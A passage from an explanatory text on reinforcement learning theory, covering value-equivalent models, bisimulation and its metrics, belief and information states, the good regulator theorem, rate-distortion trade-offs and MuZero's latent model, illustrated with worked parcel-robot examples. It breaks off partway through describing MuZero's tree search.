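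A more general version of the bound covers models trained on arbitrary functions and shows a trade-off. A larger set of functions comes closer to covering all the value functions that matter, but a model with limited capacity will fit each function in the set less well. Grimm and colleagues found cases in a small grid world where low-capacity models planned better when trained on fewer functions.

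### A light on the wall

Whether a value-equivalent model can leave out the pictures on a wall depends on which policies it has to evaluate.

We can add a light on the wall to the example of the robot that is either far from or near its goal. If the light is blue, it turns red with probability 0.3 at each step and then stays red. It has no effect on the robot's movements or rewards. A model could be right about everything else but have a light that never changes colour.

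The frozen model gives the right values for any policy that ignores the light. From far away, going is worth 9, waiting 0 and tossing a coin 8.18, whatever the light's colour. Grimm and colleagues prove more generally that if each state consists of two parts, $x$ and $y$, and the value of every policy in $\Pi$ depends only on $x$, then there are PVE models for $\Pi$ that predict $x$ correctly and send $y$ to an arbitrary fixed value.

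Requiring order-1 equivalence for all functions would rule out the frozen model. One counterexample is the function that is 1 when the light is red and 0 when it is blue. If the robot is far away and the light is blue, one update gives $0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.27$ in the environment and 0 in the frozen model.

Now consider the policy "go only when the light is red". When the light is red, being far away is worth 9, as before. When it is blue, the robot waits, and the true value $v$ satisfies

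$$v = 0.9\,(0.3 \times 9 + 0.7\,v), \qquad \text{so} \quad v = \frac{2.43}{0.37} \approx 6.57.$$

In the frozen model a blue light never turns red, so the robot waits forever and the policy's value is 0. This error matters if the robot must choose between the policy and a guaranteed reward of 5. It should follow the policy, but if it relies on the frozen model it will take the reward. A model can therefore safely get an irrelevant variable wrong only while the policies under consideration ignore that variable.

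A planner that can choose any policy avoids this problem. The best policy in the frozen model is to go regardless of the colour, which is also the best policy in the environment. Planning with the frozen model therefore gives an optimal policy, even though the model is not PVE for all deterministic policies. The approximate theory is too loose to show this. The frozen model's largest error in value is 6.57, so the theory guarantees only that the loss is at most 13.1, which is more than the robot could ever lose.

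A PVE model must give the correct value for every deterministic policy, which is more than this robot needs. One of those policies is "Go only when the light is red." If the model's rewards are right, it can value this policy correctly only if its light turns red with probability 0.3 while the robot waits far away. Once the robot is near the goal, the light can behave in any way in the model, because no policy's value depends on it there.

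The model can leave the light out and still have a guarantee if the planner considers only policies that ignore the light. The same proof then works, provided that one of these policies is optimal in the environment. But choosing this restriction requires knowing that the light can be ignored, which is itself knowledge about the environment. An agent that chooses its actions from whole camera images has no such restriction built in, and early in training its policy may well depend on the light by accident.

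## Bisimulation and other rules for merging states

Value equivalence compares whole models, while an older approach compares states. If an agent never needs to tell two states apart, its model can treat them as one. A map that merges such states is called a state abstraction. Researchers have proposed several rules for which states to merge, and bisimulation is the strictest in common use.

### Bisimulation

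A bisimulation sorts the states into groups. Any two states $s$ and $s'$ in the same group must satisfy two conditions for every action $a$:

$$r(s,a) = r(s',a), \qquad p(C \mid s,a) = p(C \mid s',a) \ \text{ for every group } C.$$

Here $p(C \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the next state is in group $C$. The two states must give the same immediate reward and have the same probability of leading to each group, but they don't have to lead to the same individual states. In the office building with ten pictures, two mail-room states with different pictures may never lead to the same next state, but taking the corridor from either one leads to a desk state with probability 0.75. All the mail-room states can therefore form one group and all the desk states another, which reduces 2,048 states to two.

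Givan, Dean and Greig (2003) compared several notions of equivalence for MDPs and judged bisimulation the most appropriate. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) traces the idea to work from 1960 on merging the states of Markov chains, which are random processes without actions or rewards. The idea is called bisimulation because two bisimilar MDPs can simulate each other.

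Putting every state in its own group is always a bisimulation, but it merges no states. The useful bisimulation is the coarsest, which merges as many states as the two conditions allow.

### Finding the coarsest bisimulation

The conditions look circular because whether two states match depends on which other states match. *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Dean and Givan, 1997) avoids this problem by starting with groups of states that are too large and splitting them.

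Consider a robot in a building with six rooms. In each room it can go left or right. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.5. Rooms 1 and 2 are identical except for a picture on the wall.

| Room | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | earns 10, errand ends | earns 10, errand ends |
| 2 | earns 10, errand ends | earns 10, errand ends |
| 3 | earns 5, leads to room 1 | earns 5, leads to room 1 |
| 4 | earns 5, leads to room 5 | earns 5, leads to room 5 |
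| 5 | earns 10, errand ends | earns 9, errand ends |
| 6 | earns 0, leads to room 1 | earns 2, stays in room 6 |

The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Group the rooms by their rewards. This gives {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5} and {6}.
2. Look for a group whose members differ in their probability of reaching some group. Room 3 leads to {1, 2} with probability 1 and room 4 with probability 0, so {3, 4} fails the test.
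3. Split that group into parts whose members agree. The groups are now {1, 2}, {3}, {4}, {5} and {6}.
4. Repeat until every group passes. Here all five pass and the algorithm stops.

The algorithm splits groups only when it has to. If two states differ in their probability of reaching a current group, they also differ for at least one of the smaller groups that group is later divided into, so no bisimulation that respects the rewards could keep them together. The number of operations is at most proportional to the number of actions times the cube of the number of states.

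That is too slow if the states are all the possible settings of many variables. Dean and Givan therefore designed the algorithm to work on descriptions of groups, such as "A is false and B is true", without listing the states. One of their examples has three true-or-false variables, and the reward depends only on A. The eight states reduce to three groups: A true, A false with B true, and A false with B false. C never matters, and B matters only while A is false. But finding the coarsest grouping from such descriptions is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

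### Five rules for merging

Bisimulation preserves more than an agent needs in order to choose well. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006) arranged five merging rules in order, from one that preserves the model to one that preserves only the best action. The same researchers restate the results in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. In the six-room building, each rule merges one more room than the last:

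| Merged states share | Groups | Is planning optimal? | Is Q-learning optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| rewards and transitions between groups | {1, 2} {3} {4} {5} {6} | yes | yes |
| action values under every policy | {1, 2, 3} {4} {5} {6} | yes | yes |
| optimal action values | {1, 2, 3, 4} {5} {6} | yes | yes |
| a best action and its value | {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} {6} | yes | yes, but the values may not settle |
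| a best action | {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6} | not always | not always |

Q-learning is the standard form of the model-free learning described earlier. The last two columns give the general results that Walsh and colleagues report, not just results for this building.

Room 3 gives a reward of 5 immediately and 10 one step later, so its value is $5 + 0.5 \times 10 = 10$ under any policy. It has the same values as rooms 1 and 2 but different rewards.

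Room 4 is also worth 10 if the robot goes left in room 5, but only $5 + 0.5 \times 9 = 9.5$ if it goes right there, so room 4 can join the group only if the rule ignores bad policies. Going right in room 5 is worth 9, so room 5 can join only if the rule also ignores the values of inferior actions.

In room 6, going left is worth $0.5 \times 10 = 5$. Going right once and then left is worth $2 + 0.5 \times 5 = 4.5$. So left is the best action here too, but its value is half as large as elsewhere.

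### How the coarsest rule misleads an agent

With all six rooms in one group, the robot can still follow an optimal policy of always going left, but it has trouble working out that policy from the merged problem.

A merged model needs one reward and one set of transition probabilities for each group and action. As Josiah Hanna explains in his lecture slides, these are weighted averages over the states in the group. A natural weight is how often the agent is in each state.

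Suppose every errand starts in room 6 and the robot explores by tossing a fair coin at each step. On average it spends two steps in room 6 and one in room 1. In the merged model, left earns $(0 + 0 + 10)/3 \approx 3.33$ and right earns $(2 + 2 + 10)/3 \approx 4.67$. After either action the errand continues with probability 2/3. Going right forever is therefore worth

$$\frac{4.67}{1 - 0.5 \times 2/3} = 7,$$

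while going left once and then right is worth about 5.67. A planner chooses right, and Q-learning on the same experience settles on the same two values. The robot then stays in room 6 forever, earning 2 per step, which is worth 4 instead of 5.

The merged model groups the room that left leads to, worth 10, with the room that right leads back to, worth 5. In the model, the two actions then differ only in immediate reward, which favours right. A robot that tried each policy in the real building and compared the totals would still choose left. Walsh and colleagues note that such methods, called policy search, may still be effective.

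If merged states must also share the value of their best action, the problem disappears, because the next group then has a single correct value. In the group {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}, left is worth exactly 10, and right is worth between 9 and 10, depending on how often the robot is in room 5. The value of right may keep changing if the robot's behaviour does, but it stays below 10 as long as the robot sometimes visits room 5.

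Walsh and colleagues show the same failure in a grid world with four variables: two for position, a colour and a counter. One action has a larger penalty when the colour variable is higher, so a rule that preserves optimal action values has to keep the colour as well as the position. A rule that preserves only the best action and its value needs just the position, and one that preserves only the best action needs just the horizontal coordinate. Planning with that coordinate alone gives a suboptimal policy.

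An agent can find bisimilar states from the model alone, but the coarser rules group states by their optimal values, which the agent knows only after it has solved the problem. Walsh and colleagues think the extra work is worthwhile if the agent can reuse the groups in later tasks.

### Merged states and proper value equivalence

Merging bisimilar states gives a model whose Bellman updates are correct for any policy that acts the same way in merged states and any function that assigns them the same value. The model is therefore properly value equivalent (PVE) for all such policies.

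The merged model need not be PVE for other policies. In the earlier example of a robot with a light on the wall, the light affects neither movement nor reward, so bisimulation merges its two colours. The merged model cannot be used to evaluate "go only when the light is red", because it contains no light. Planning with it is still safe, because bisimilar states have the same optimal action values and so at least one optimal policy ignores the light. Bisimulation therefore tests whether a planner can ignore a variable, though applying the test exactly requires the full model.

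Merging rooms 1, 2 and 3 also gives a PVE model for policies that treat merged states alike, but its individual predictions are wrong. With equal weights, the group earns $25/3$ per step and the errand continues with probability 1/3. No room behaves like that, but the value is correct:

$$\frac{25/3}{1 - 0.5/3} = 10.$$

Once room 4 joins the group, the model is no longer PVE even for these policies. If the robot goes right in room 5, room 4 is worth 9.5 and room 1 is worth 10, but the merged model must give them the same value. The model still leads to an optimal plan because it has the right values for the best policy.

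PVE also allows errors that have nothing to do with merging, as in the earlier model of a robot that never reaches its goal.

### Measuring how nearly two states match

Bisimulation requires exact equality, and an agent that estimates probabilities from experience will almost never find it. If two junctions lead to the goal with probabilities 0.75 and 0.74, bisimulation separates them just as completely as it separates the goal from a dead end.

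Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2004), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, replaced the yes-or-no test with a distance. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it satisfies

$$d(s,s') = \max_a \Big( c_R\, |r(s,a) - r(s',a)| + c_T\, T_d\big(p(\cdot \mid s,a),\, p(\cdot \mid s',a)\big) \Big).$$

The weights $c_R$ and $c_T$ are positive and sum to at most 1. A natural choice is $c_R = 1 - \gamma$ and $c_T = \gamma$. The term $T_d$ is the Kantorovich distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other, where $d(u,u')$ is the distance from state $u$ to state $u'$.

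Since $d$ appears on both sides of the formula, the calculation starts with all distances at zero and applies the formula repeatedly. The distances rise towards a limit, in which two states have distance zero exactly when they are bisimilar.

Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$, there is only one action, the goal earns 1 per step forever, and the dead end earns nothing. Each junction earns nothing and leads to the goal with its stated probability and otherwise to the dead end. With repeated applications of the formula, the distance between the goal and the dead end goes from 0 to 0.1, then 0.19, then 0.271, and approaches 1. The junctions' probabilities of leading to the goal differ by 0.01. That much probability has to move between the goal and the dead end, so the distance between the junctions approaches $0.9 \times 0.01 \times 1 = 0.009$.

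When $c_T$ is at least $\gamma$, the distance limits how much the optimal values can differ:

$$c_R\, |V^*(s) - V^*(s')| \le d(s,s').$$

For the junctions, this bound is $0.009/0.1 = 0.09$, which is exactly the difference between their values, 6.75 and 6.66. The proof follows the Bellman equation. Two states can differ in value only through their immediate rewards or the values of the states that follow, and the formula for $d$ bounds both contributions at every step.

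The bound is much weaker for merging. Ferns and colleagues prove that if every state is within $\varepsilon$ of its group's chosen central state, the merged value is within $2\varepsilon/(c_R(1-\gamma))$ of the true one. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.009$, this allows an error of 1.8 on a scale from 0 to 10. In a test on a five-by-five grid, a more detailed version of the bound was much tighter and followed the shape of the true error, but it loosened as $\gamma$ rose.

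They also tested a distance that was 100 to 10,000 times faster to compute. It first finds the exact bisimulation groups and then treats any two different groups as equally far apart. At high $\gamma$, however, it jumped from merging no states to merging all of them as the tolerance increased.

With approximate merging, there is no longer a single coarsest grouping, because state A may be close to B and B close to C while A is far from C. Even-Dar and Mansour prove in *Approximate Equivalence of Markov Decision Processes* that finding the smallest approximately equivalent MDP is NP-hard even when the states are listed in a table.

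### Bisimulation in deep learning

When states are camera images, there are far too many for an agent to compare every pair. Deep-learning methods instead train an encoder, a neural network that turns each image into a short list of numbers called a code. Ideally, images that differ only in irrelevant details get similar codes.

The main designs date from 2019 to 2021. DeepMDP, by Gelada and colleagues (2019), trains the code to predict the reward and the distribution of the next code, which correspond to the two conditions of bisimulation. Deep Bisimulation for Control (2021) applies the metric directly by training the encoder on pairs of images so that the distance between two codes matches the difference in reward plus the discounted distance between the predicted next codes. MICo (2021), by Castro and colleagues, avoids the computationally demanding Kantorovich calculation by sampling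 a next state for each member of a pair and using the distance between the samples.

These later methods compare states under one policy instead of under every action. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) credits this variant of bisimulation to Castro (2020). The variant is easier to learn from experience, but it can merge two states that differ only in the results of actions the policy never takes.

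According to *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Deep Bisimulation for Control made agents more robust to visual distractions, but its codes could spread out without limit or collapse to a single point. Collapse is a particular danger when rewards are sparse. If the agent has not yet found any reward, every pair of states in its data has a reward difference of zero, so a distance of zero everywhere satisfies the formula. This follows from the definition of bisimulation, under which all states in an MDP without rewards are bisimilar if every action is available in every state. An agent that merges them all may be unable to represent the differences it needs to find its first reward.

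Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021) limited the size of the codes to stop them spreading. To prevent collapse, they added rewards that the agent generates itself, and trained the codes so that the action leading from one state to the next could be identified from them. This training makes the codes keep whatever the agent's actions change, even if it has had no bearing on reward so far.

Researchers were still working on these faults in 2025 and 2026. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the usual metric defines the reward difference too loosely to separate some situations. They also object to its fixed weights, because the relative importance of rewards and next states varies between tasks and during training. Their version measures state-action pairs and adapts the weights, and they report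 good results on two standard sets of simulated control tasks.

*Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) addresses sparse rewards by replacing the observed rewards in the metric's formula with samples from a learned reward predictor. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, the average distance between states in the region without rewards stays above zero, so these states cannot all merge into one. The proof does not guarantee that the distances reflect differences that matter for the task.

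*Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) builds the two conditions into a training objective without computing distances between pairs. One term favors codes that contain all the information needed to predict the current reward. The other favors codes that predict the next code as well as the full history would.

### A new reward can split merged states

Every bisimulation is defined for a particular reward function. Suppose the picture in room 2 is the seascape, and a new errand gives a reward of 12 for a delivery there and still 10 for one in room 1. The algorithm now separates the two rooms in its first step. If the building also had a copy of room 3 that led to room 2, the algorithm would separate the copy from the original in the next step, and further splits could spread backwards through the building. A robot that had stored only the old groups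 could not tell room 1 from room 2.

If future rewards are unknown, the designer can start the algorithm from a finer grouping that separates any states whose rewards might someday differ. The resulting model remains usable for new errands, but it may be no smaller than the original. In the building with ten pictures, all 2,048 states have to stay separate if each picture might matter later.

In *Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling*, Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) choose variables separately for each task. In their illustration, one task needs the first and second variables and another needs the second and third. They keep the variables that directly affect the reward and the variables that affect those one step earlier. Their definition goes back only that one step, whereas the bisimulation algorithm continues until nothing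 changes. For example, a key might open a door that a robot must pass through to reach its desk, with a reward that depends directly only on the robot's position. Bisimulation keeps the key, even though it is two steps back from the robot's position.

Walsh and colleagues propose keeping a variable for future tasks if any sampled task needed it. They acknowledge that if the sample is small or the new task is unusual, the kept variables may not be enough to find the optimal policy.

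## Sufficient statistics when the state is hidden

So far, the agent has known which state it is in. Most agents receive only observations, such as camera images or sensor readings, that leave part of the state hidden. They have to rely on memory, so asking how much an agent must know also means asking what it must remember. A sufficient statistic is a summary of the past that keeps everything relevant to a given prediction or decision.

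### Belief states

Suppose cleaners sometimes block the parcel robot's corridor. The robot cannot see into the corridor from the mail room, but a sensor reports "clear" or "blocked" once a minute, and each report is right with probability 0.8. Between reports, the corridor changes from clear to blocked, or back, with probability 0.1.

A belief state gives the probability of each hidden state, given everything the agent has observed and done. Here it is one number, the probability $b$ that the corridor is blocked. The robot first allows for a possible change since the last report, then applies Bayes' rule. After a "blocked" report,

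$$\bar{b} = 0.9\,b + 0.1\,(1-b), \qquad b' = \frac{0.8\,\bar{b}}{0.8\,\bar{b} + 0.2\,(1-\bar{b})}.$$

After a "clear" report, 0.8 and 0.2 swap in the second formula. If $b$ starts at 0.5, one "blocked" report raises it to 0.80, a second to 0.92 and a third to 0.95.

The belief state is sufficient for every task in this environment. Whatever the rewards are, the expected reward of an action is an average over the hidden states, weighted by the belief. The belief also determines the probability of each possible next report, and the belief and that report together determine the next belief. A planner can therefore treat the problem as an ordinary MDP whose states are beliefs.

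A single task may need much less. Suppose the robot must leave now. The corridor earns 10 if it is clear and 0 if it is blocked, while a detour always earns 4. The corridor is better when $10(1-b) > 4$, that is, when $b < 0.6$. The robot therefore needs only one bit of information, whether its belief $b$ is below 0.6.

That bit is no longer enough if the robot can wait for another report. The bit is the same after one "blocked" report or three, because $b$ is above 0.6 in both cases. But if a "clear" report comes next, $b$ falls to 0.42 in the first case, and the robot should take the corridor. In the second case, $b$ falls only to 0.61, and the detour is still better.

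A practical drawback of belief states for learning agents is that computing $b$ requires the robot to know how often the corridor changes and how reliable the sensor is. The classical theory shows only that belief states are sufficient. Nayebi (2026) proves in *What Capable Agents Must Know* that strong performance on certain families of prediction tasks makes belief-like memory necessary.

### Information states

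Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, set out what a summary must do to support planning, without requiring it to describe the hidden state. Let $H_t$ be the history up to time $t$ and $Z_t$ a summary computed from it. The summary is an information state if, for every history and every action $A_t$, it meets two conditions:

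- It predicts the reward: $\mathbb{E}[R_t \mid H_t, A_t] = \mathbb{E}[R_t \mid Z_t, A_t]$.
- It predicts its own next value: $P(Z_{t+1} \mid H_t, A_t) = P(Z_{t+1} \mid Z_t, A_t)$.

These are essentially the conditions for bisimulation, applied to histories instead of states.

The proof that an information state is enough for optimal planning works backwards from the final step. At that step only the immediate reward matters, and the information state predicts it. One step earlier, the information state predicts the immediate reward and the probability of each possible next information state, whose value the planner has already computed correctly. The same argument applies at every earlier step.

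The full history and the belief state are always information states, but some problems have much smaller ones. In one of Subramanian and colleagues' examples, a machine costs more to run as it wears out. An agent can keep the machine running or pay to stop and inspect it, and after an inspection can repair or replace it. The agent needs to remember only the machine's condition after the last inspection, repair or replacement and the time since then. With ten possible conditions, a belief state is a list of ten probabilities, while this summary is two whole numbers. The agent can also track those numbers without knowing how fast the machine wears, so it can learn when to inspect by ordinary reinforcement learning.

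An information state doesn't have to predict the agent's observations. Suppose a screen in the mail room shows seven adverts in a fixed cycle, and the adverts don't affect the corridor or the reward. The belief $b$ about the corridor is still an information state, even though it doesn't help predict the next advert. Some earlier definitions also required the summary to predict the hidden state, which would rule out many of these smaller summaries.

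An information state can contain more than the agent needs to choose well. When the robot has to leave at once, it needs only one bit to choose its route, but that bit fails the first condition because it does not determine the corridor's expected reward, $10(1-b)$. Meeting the conditions guarantees good planning, but a smaller memory that fails them may also be enough.

### Summaries that are only approximately right

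An agent that learns its summary from data will meet the conditions only approximately. Suppose its reward predictions are wrong by at most $\varepsilon$, and the predicted distribution of its next summary is within a distance $\delta$ of the true one. Subramanian and colleagues prove that planning with the summary estimates the optimal value to within

$$\alpha = \frac{\varepsilon + \gamma\,\rho\,\delta}{1-\gamma},$$

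and that the resulting policy loses at most $2\alpha$ compared with the best policy that uses the full history. The factor $\rho$ measures how much a prediction error can matter to the value. If $\delta$ is the sum of the absolute errors in the probabilities, $\rho$ is half the difference between the highest and lowest values that the planner computes.

For example, if $\gamma = 0.9$ and values lie between 0 and 10, then $\rho = 5$. If the reward predictions are off by at most 0.1 and the summary's predictions misplace 1% of the probability ($\delta = 0.02$), then $\alpha = (0.1 + 0.09)/0.1 = 1.9$ and the loss is at most 3.8. Making both errors ten times smaller reduces the bound to 0.38.

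The agent can train its summary by minimizing a weighted sum of $\varepsilon^2$ and $\delta^2$. Recurrent neural networks, which carry a learned memory from one step to the next, had already performed well on benchmarks with hidden states. But Subramanian and colleagues note that those methods had no such guarantee.

### Summaries that predict every observation

Other researchers define the state of a system by what it implies about future observations. A predictive state representation (PSR), which Michael Littman and colleagues introduced in the early 2000s, replaces hidden states with predictions about tests. A test is a sequence of actions and a set of possible results, and the prediction is the probability of getting one of those results if the agent takes those actions.

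The corridor needs only one test, which is to wait a minute and see whether the report is "blocked". The probability of that report is $0.26 + 0.48\,b$, so anyone who knows it can recover $b$. The PSR and the belief state contain the same information here, but an agent can check the PSR's prediction directly against its observations, which makes PSRs convenient for learning.

Computational mechanics, which studies the structure of random processes, has a similar concept called the causal state. Two pasts belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for all possible futures. Causal states are the smallest summary that predicts the process as well as its full past does. James Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced the theory in 1989 for processes that nobody controls, so the original definition includes neither actions nor rewards.

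The smallest summary sufficient for prediction may be much larger than a decision requires. In the mail room, it has to record which of the seven adverts is showing, because this determines the next one. That multiplies the number of states by seven without helping the robot choose a route. Static on the screen would add no states, since past static does not help predict future static. The extra size therefore comes from patterns that are predictable but irrelevant to the task. However, the summary stays usable if a later errand depends on the adverts.

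### How varied tasks force an agent to keep the full posterior

In Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem, a "model" is only a rule for choosing responses, and the proof assumes the regulator sees the system's state directly. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), Wentworth uses uncertainty about later tasks to repair the theorem.

Wentworth first considers a regulator that sees only data about the system. Its best response depends on the data only through the posterior, the probability of each system state given the data. The simplest optimal regulator therefore behaves as if it computed the posterior and then discarded the data, though it need not actually do so. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends work of this kind to outcomes that are still random once the system's state and the regulator's response are fixed.

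To get a model inside the regulator, Wentworth gives it information in two rounds. The regulator first receives data $X$ about a system $S$ and compresses it into a summary $M$. It then receives $Y$, which determines the game it has to play, and chooses its response based on $M$ and $Y$. $X$ matters to the result only through what it reveals about $S$.

The parcel robot can be put in this position. Suppose the corridor now stays either clear or blocked all day, with equal probability. The sensor sends four reports overnight, and the robot can keep a short note about them. In the morning it learns how much the detour pays and has to choose a route. There are 16 possible sequences of reports, but the posterior depends only on how many were "blocked":

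| "Blocked" reports | Probability of being blocked | Detour pays 4 | Detour pays 8 | Detour pays 9.8 | Detour pays 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.004 | corridor | corridor | corridor | corridor |
| 1 | 0.059 | corridor | corridor | detour | corridor |
| 2 | 0.5 | corridor | detour | detour | corridor |
| 3 | 0.941 | detour | detour | detour | corridor |
| 4 | 0.996 | detour | detour | detour | detour |

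If the detour's reward is always 4, the note only has to separate two groups: up to two "blocked" reports, and three or more. If the reward might be 4 or 8, the robot also has to distinguish two "blocked" reports from zero or one, which makes three groups. Adding 9.8 as a possible reward makes four groups, and adding 0.3 makes five, at which point the note determines the posterior exactly.

Adding more games of this kind never requires a larger note, because their payoffs depend on the corridor and the order of the reports adds no information about it. The robot never needs to sort the 16 possible sequences of reports into more than five groups.

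The general proof has the same two parts. If two sets of data give the same posterior, the same response is best for both in every game, so a minimal summary does not distinguish them. If they give different posteriors, a sufficiently varied set of games includes one in which the best responses differ, and a regulator that summarized both data sets the same way would respond wrongly to at least one. The minimal summary therefore corresponds one-to-one with the posterior. Wentworth assumes for simplicity that there is only one optimal strategy.

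The summary can have any format that determines the posterior. The robot could write down the number of "blocked" reports without ever calculating a probability. If there were no penalty for storage, it could also keep all four reports in order. Varied games and optimal play force the regulator to keep enough information to determine the posterior, and the storage penalty stops it from keeping more.

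The theorem requires that, for every two different posteriors the data can produce, at least one game has a different best response under each. A difference in score alone is not enough. For example, a toll that the robot pays on both routes changes its earnings but not its choice, so it can leave the toll out of its note. It can also leave out the adverts if no game depends on them.

The posterior in these examples describes only the system's current state, not its transition kernel. But $S$ could also stand for fixed facts about the environment, such as its transition probabilities. An agent that explores first and receives its tasks later would then have to keep its posterior over those probabilities, if the possible tasks were varied enough.

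*What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* (Vakalis, 2026) reports a related pattern in neural networks. The experiments used a model in the style of DreamerV3, an agent that learns to predict in an internal code. The model received camera images that depended on four slowly changing hidden variables and a much more conspicuous distraction. Vakalis trained it to predict between one and four independent combinations of those variables, and in each case the number that could be read from its code matched the number it was trained to predict. The match holds only for variables that the rest of the training, such as image reconstruction, does not already preserve.

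### Trading information against performance

Wentworth's theorem requires optimal play, but an agent with limited memory may be unable to play optimally. Suppose the detour is worth 4 or 8 with equal probability, and the robot's note holds only one bit, so it can distinguish two groups rather than the three it needs. The robot does best by recording whether it received at least two "blocked" reports. After a tie, it will take the detour even when the detour is worth only 4 and the corridor is worth 5. This lowers its average reward by about 0.08 per delivery.

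Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon developed for compressing signals, describes such trade-offs in general. For a source $X$ and a compressed version $Z$, the rate-distortion function is

$$\mathcal{R}(D) = \min\, I(X;Z) \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbb{E}[d(X,Z)] \le D.$$

Here $I(X;Z)$ is the information that $Z$ carries about $X$, and the distortion $d$ measures the harm done by using $Z$ in place of $X$. For example, a perfect map of 100 corridors, each equally likely to be clear or blocked, contains 100 bits. If the map may mislabel 10% of the corridors on average, 53 bits are enough.

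That measure treats every corridor as equally important. In *Deciding What to Model*, Arumugam and Van Roy (2022) use a distortion that depends on what the agent will use its model for. The source is the true environment, which the agent is uncertain about, and the compressed version is a simplified model. The distortion is the square of the largest difference between the environment's and the model's Bellman updates, over a chosen set of policies and value functions. A distortion of zero is exact value equivalence, so $\mathcal{R}(D)$ is the least information about the environment that an approximately value-equivalent model can contain.

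The motivating example is an environment made of $N$ component environments that run side by side. Each action affects all of them, and the rewards from the $n$th are at most $1/n$. An agent using posterior sampling, a standard method, draws a possible environment from its current beliefs, plans for it, acts and updates the beliefs. The agent keeps trying to learn every component, however small the rewards. With 1,000 components, the first 100 provide up to 69% of the maximum total reward, so an agent with little time or memory should start with those.

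Arumugam and Van Roy add a step to posterior sampling. The agent compresses the sampled environment to the chosen tolerance $D$ and plans for the simplified version. They prove that over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each, with rewards between 0 and 1, the expected total regret is at most

$$\sqrt{\bar{\Gamma}\, K\, \mathcal{R}(D)} + 2KH\sqrt{D}.$$

The square-root term accounts for the regret from learning the simplified model, and the remaining term for the regret from the simplification itself. The constant $\bar{\Gamma}$ bounds the squared regret the agent incurs per unit of information gained.

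Suppose $H = 10$, $\bar{\Gamma} = 100$, and an exactly value-equivalent model requires 500 nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Suppose also that an agent that accepts errors of 0.01 per update, so that $D = 0.0001$, needs only 50 nats. Over 10,000 episodes, the bound is about 9,100 for the simplified model and 22,400 for the exact one. Over a million episodes, the bounds are about 271,000 and 224,000, respectively. They cross at about 584,000 episodes, because the simplification adds the same amount to the bound in every episode, while the part of the bound due to learning grows more slowly. A simpler model is therefore more attractive when experience is limited.

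The guarantee assumes that a single $\bar{\Gamma}$ works for every episode, and Arumugam and Van Roy leave establishing this to future work. Their method builds on *Deciding What to Learn* (2021), which used rate-distortion theory to let an agent choose a learning target easier to reach than the optimal policy.

A designer who knows the agent's capacity can instead fix the number of bits and look for the smallest achievable distortion. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load* (2023) defines an agent's capacity as the number of bits it can use from its beliefs about the world to choose its current action. In *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning*, Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues (2022) contrast this work on what to learn with an older approach that treats the policy as a communication channel of limited capacity.

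The amount of information needed also depends on what the model is for. Arumugam and Van Roy prove that, at a given tolerance, removing policies or value functions from the set the model must handle never increases the number of bits required. They also try a distortion that compares only the optimal action values. At zero distortion, the most compressed model contains no information about the environment beyond those values. For problems with finitely many states, using this distortion reduces their regret bound by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{|\mathcal{S}|/H}$, where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states and $H$ is the number of steps per episode. With 1,000 states and ten-step episodes, the bound is about ten times smaller, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

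## How MuZero learns and plans with a latent model

The results so far concern which simplified models are good enough for planning, but an agent still has to learn one, often from images. The best-known system that does this is MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) trained MuZero's model to predict only what its planner uses.

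MuZero's predecessor, AlphaZero, played Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level by searching through possible continuations. It needed the rules of the game to compute each next position exactly (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). MuZero instead searches with a latent model, a learned model that predicts using an internal representation.

### Three functions

MuZero's model has three parts, all of them neural networks:

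$$s^0 = h(o_1, \dots, o_t), \qquad (r^k, s^k) = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad (p^k, v^k) = f(s^k).$$

The representation function $h$ turns the observations so far into a latent state $s^0$. The dynamics function $g$ takes a latent state and an action, and returns a predicted reward and the next latent state. The prediction function $f$ takes a latent state and returns a value $v$ and a policy $p$, which gives a probability for each action. The superscript is the number of imagined actions, so $s^3$ is the latent state after three.

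In Atari games, $h$ compresses the last 32 frames and actions from about 1.2 million numbers to 9,216. The other two functions work only on this compressed code, so MuZero doesn't need to generate images.

### One search

Suppose the parcel robot's corridor is always clear, a delivery earns 9 and the discount factor is 0.8. The robot has two actions. "Go" takes it to the other end of the corridor. At the desk, "Hand over" earns the reward and returns the robot to the mail room. In the mail room, it wastes a step. The true values are 20 for the mail room and 25 for the desk.

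A partly trained MuZero predicts the rewards correctly but values the mail room at 18 and the desk at 23. Its policy gives "go" a probability of 0.6 in the mail room and 0.3 at the desk.

To choose an action, MuZero builds a tree of latent states through repeated simulations. Each simulation starts at the current state and follows, at every node, the action with the highest score:

$$\text{score}(a) = \bar{Q}(s,a) + c\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1 + N(s,a)}\,P(s,a).$$

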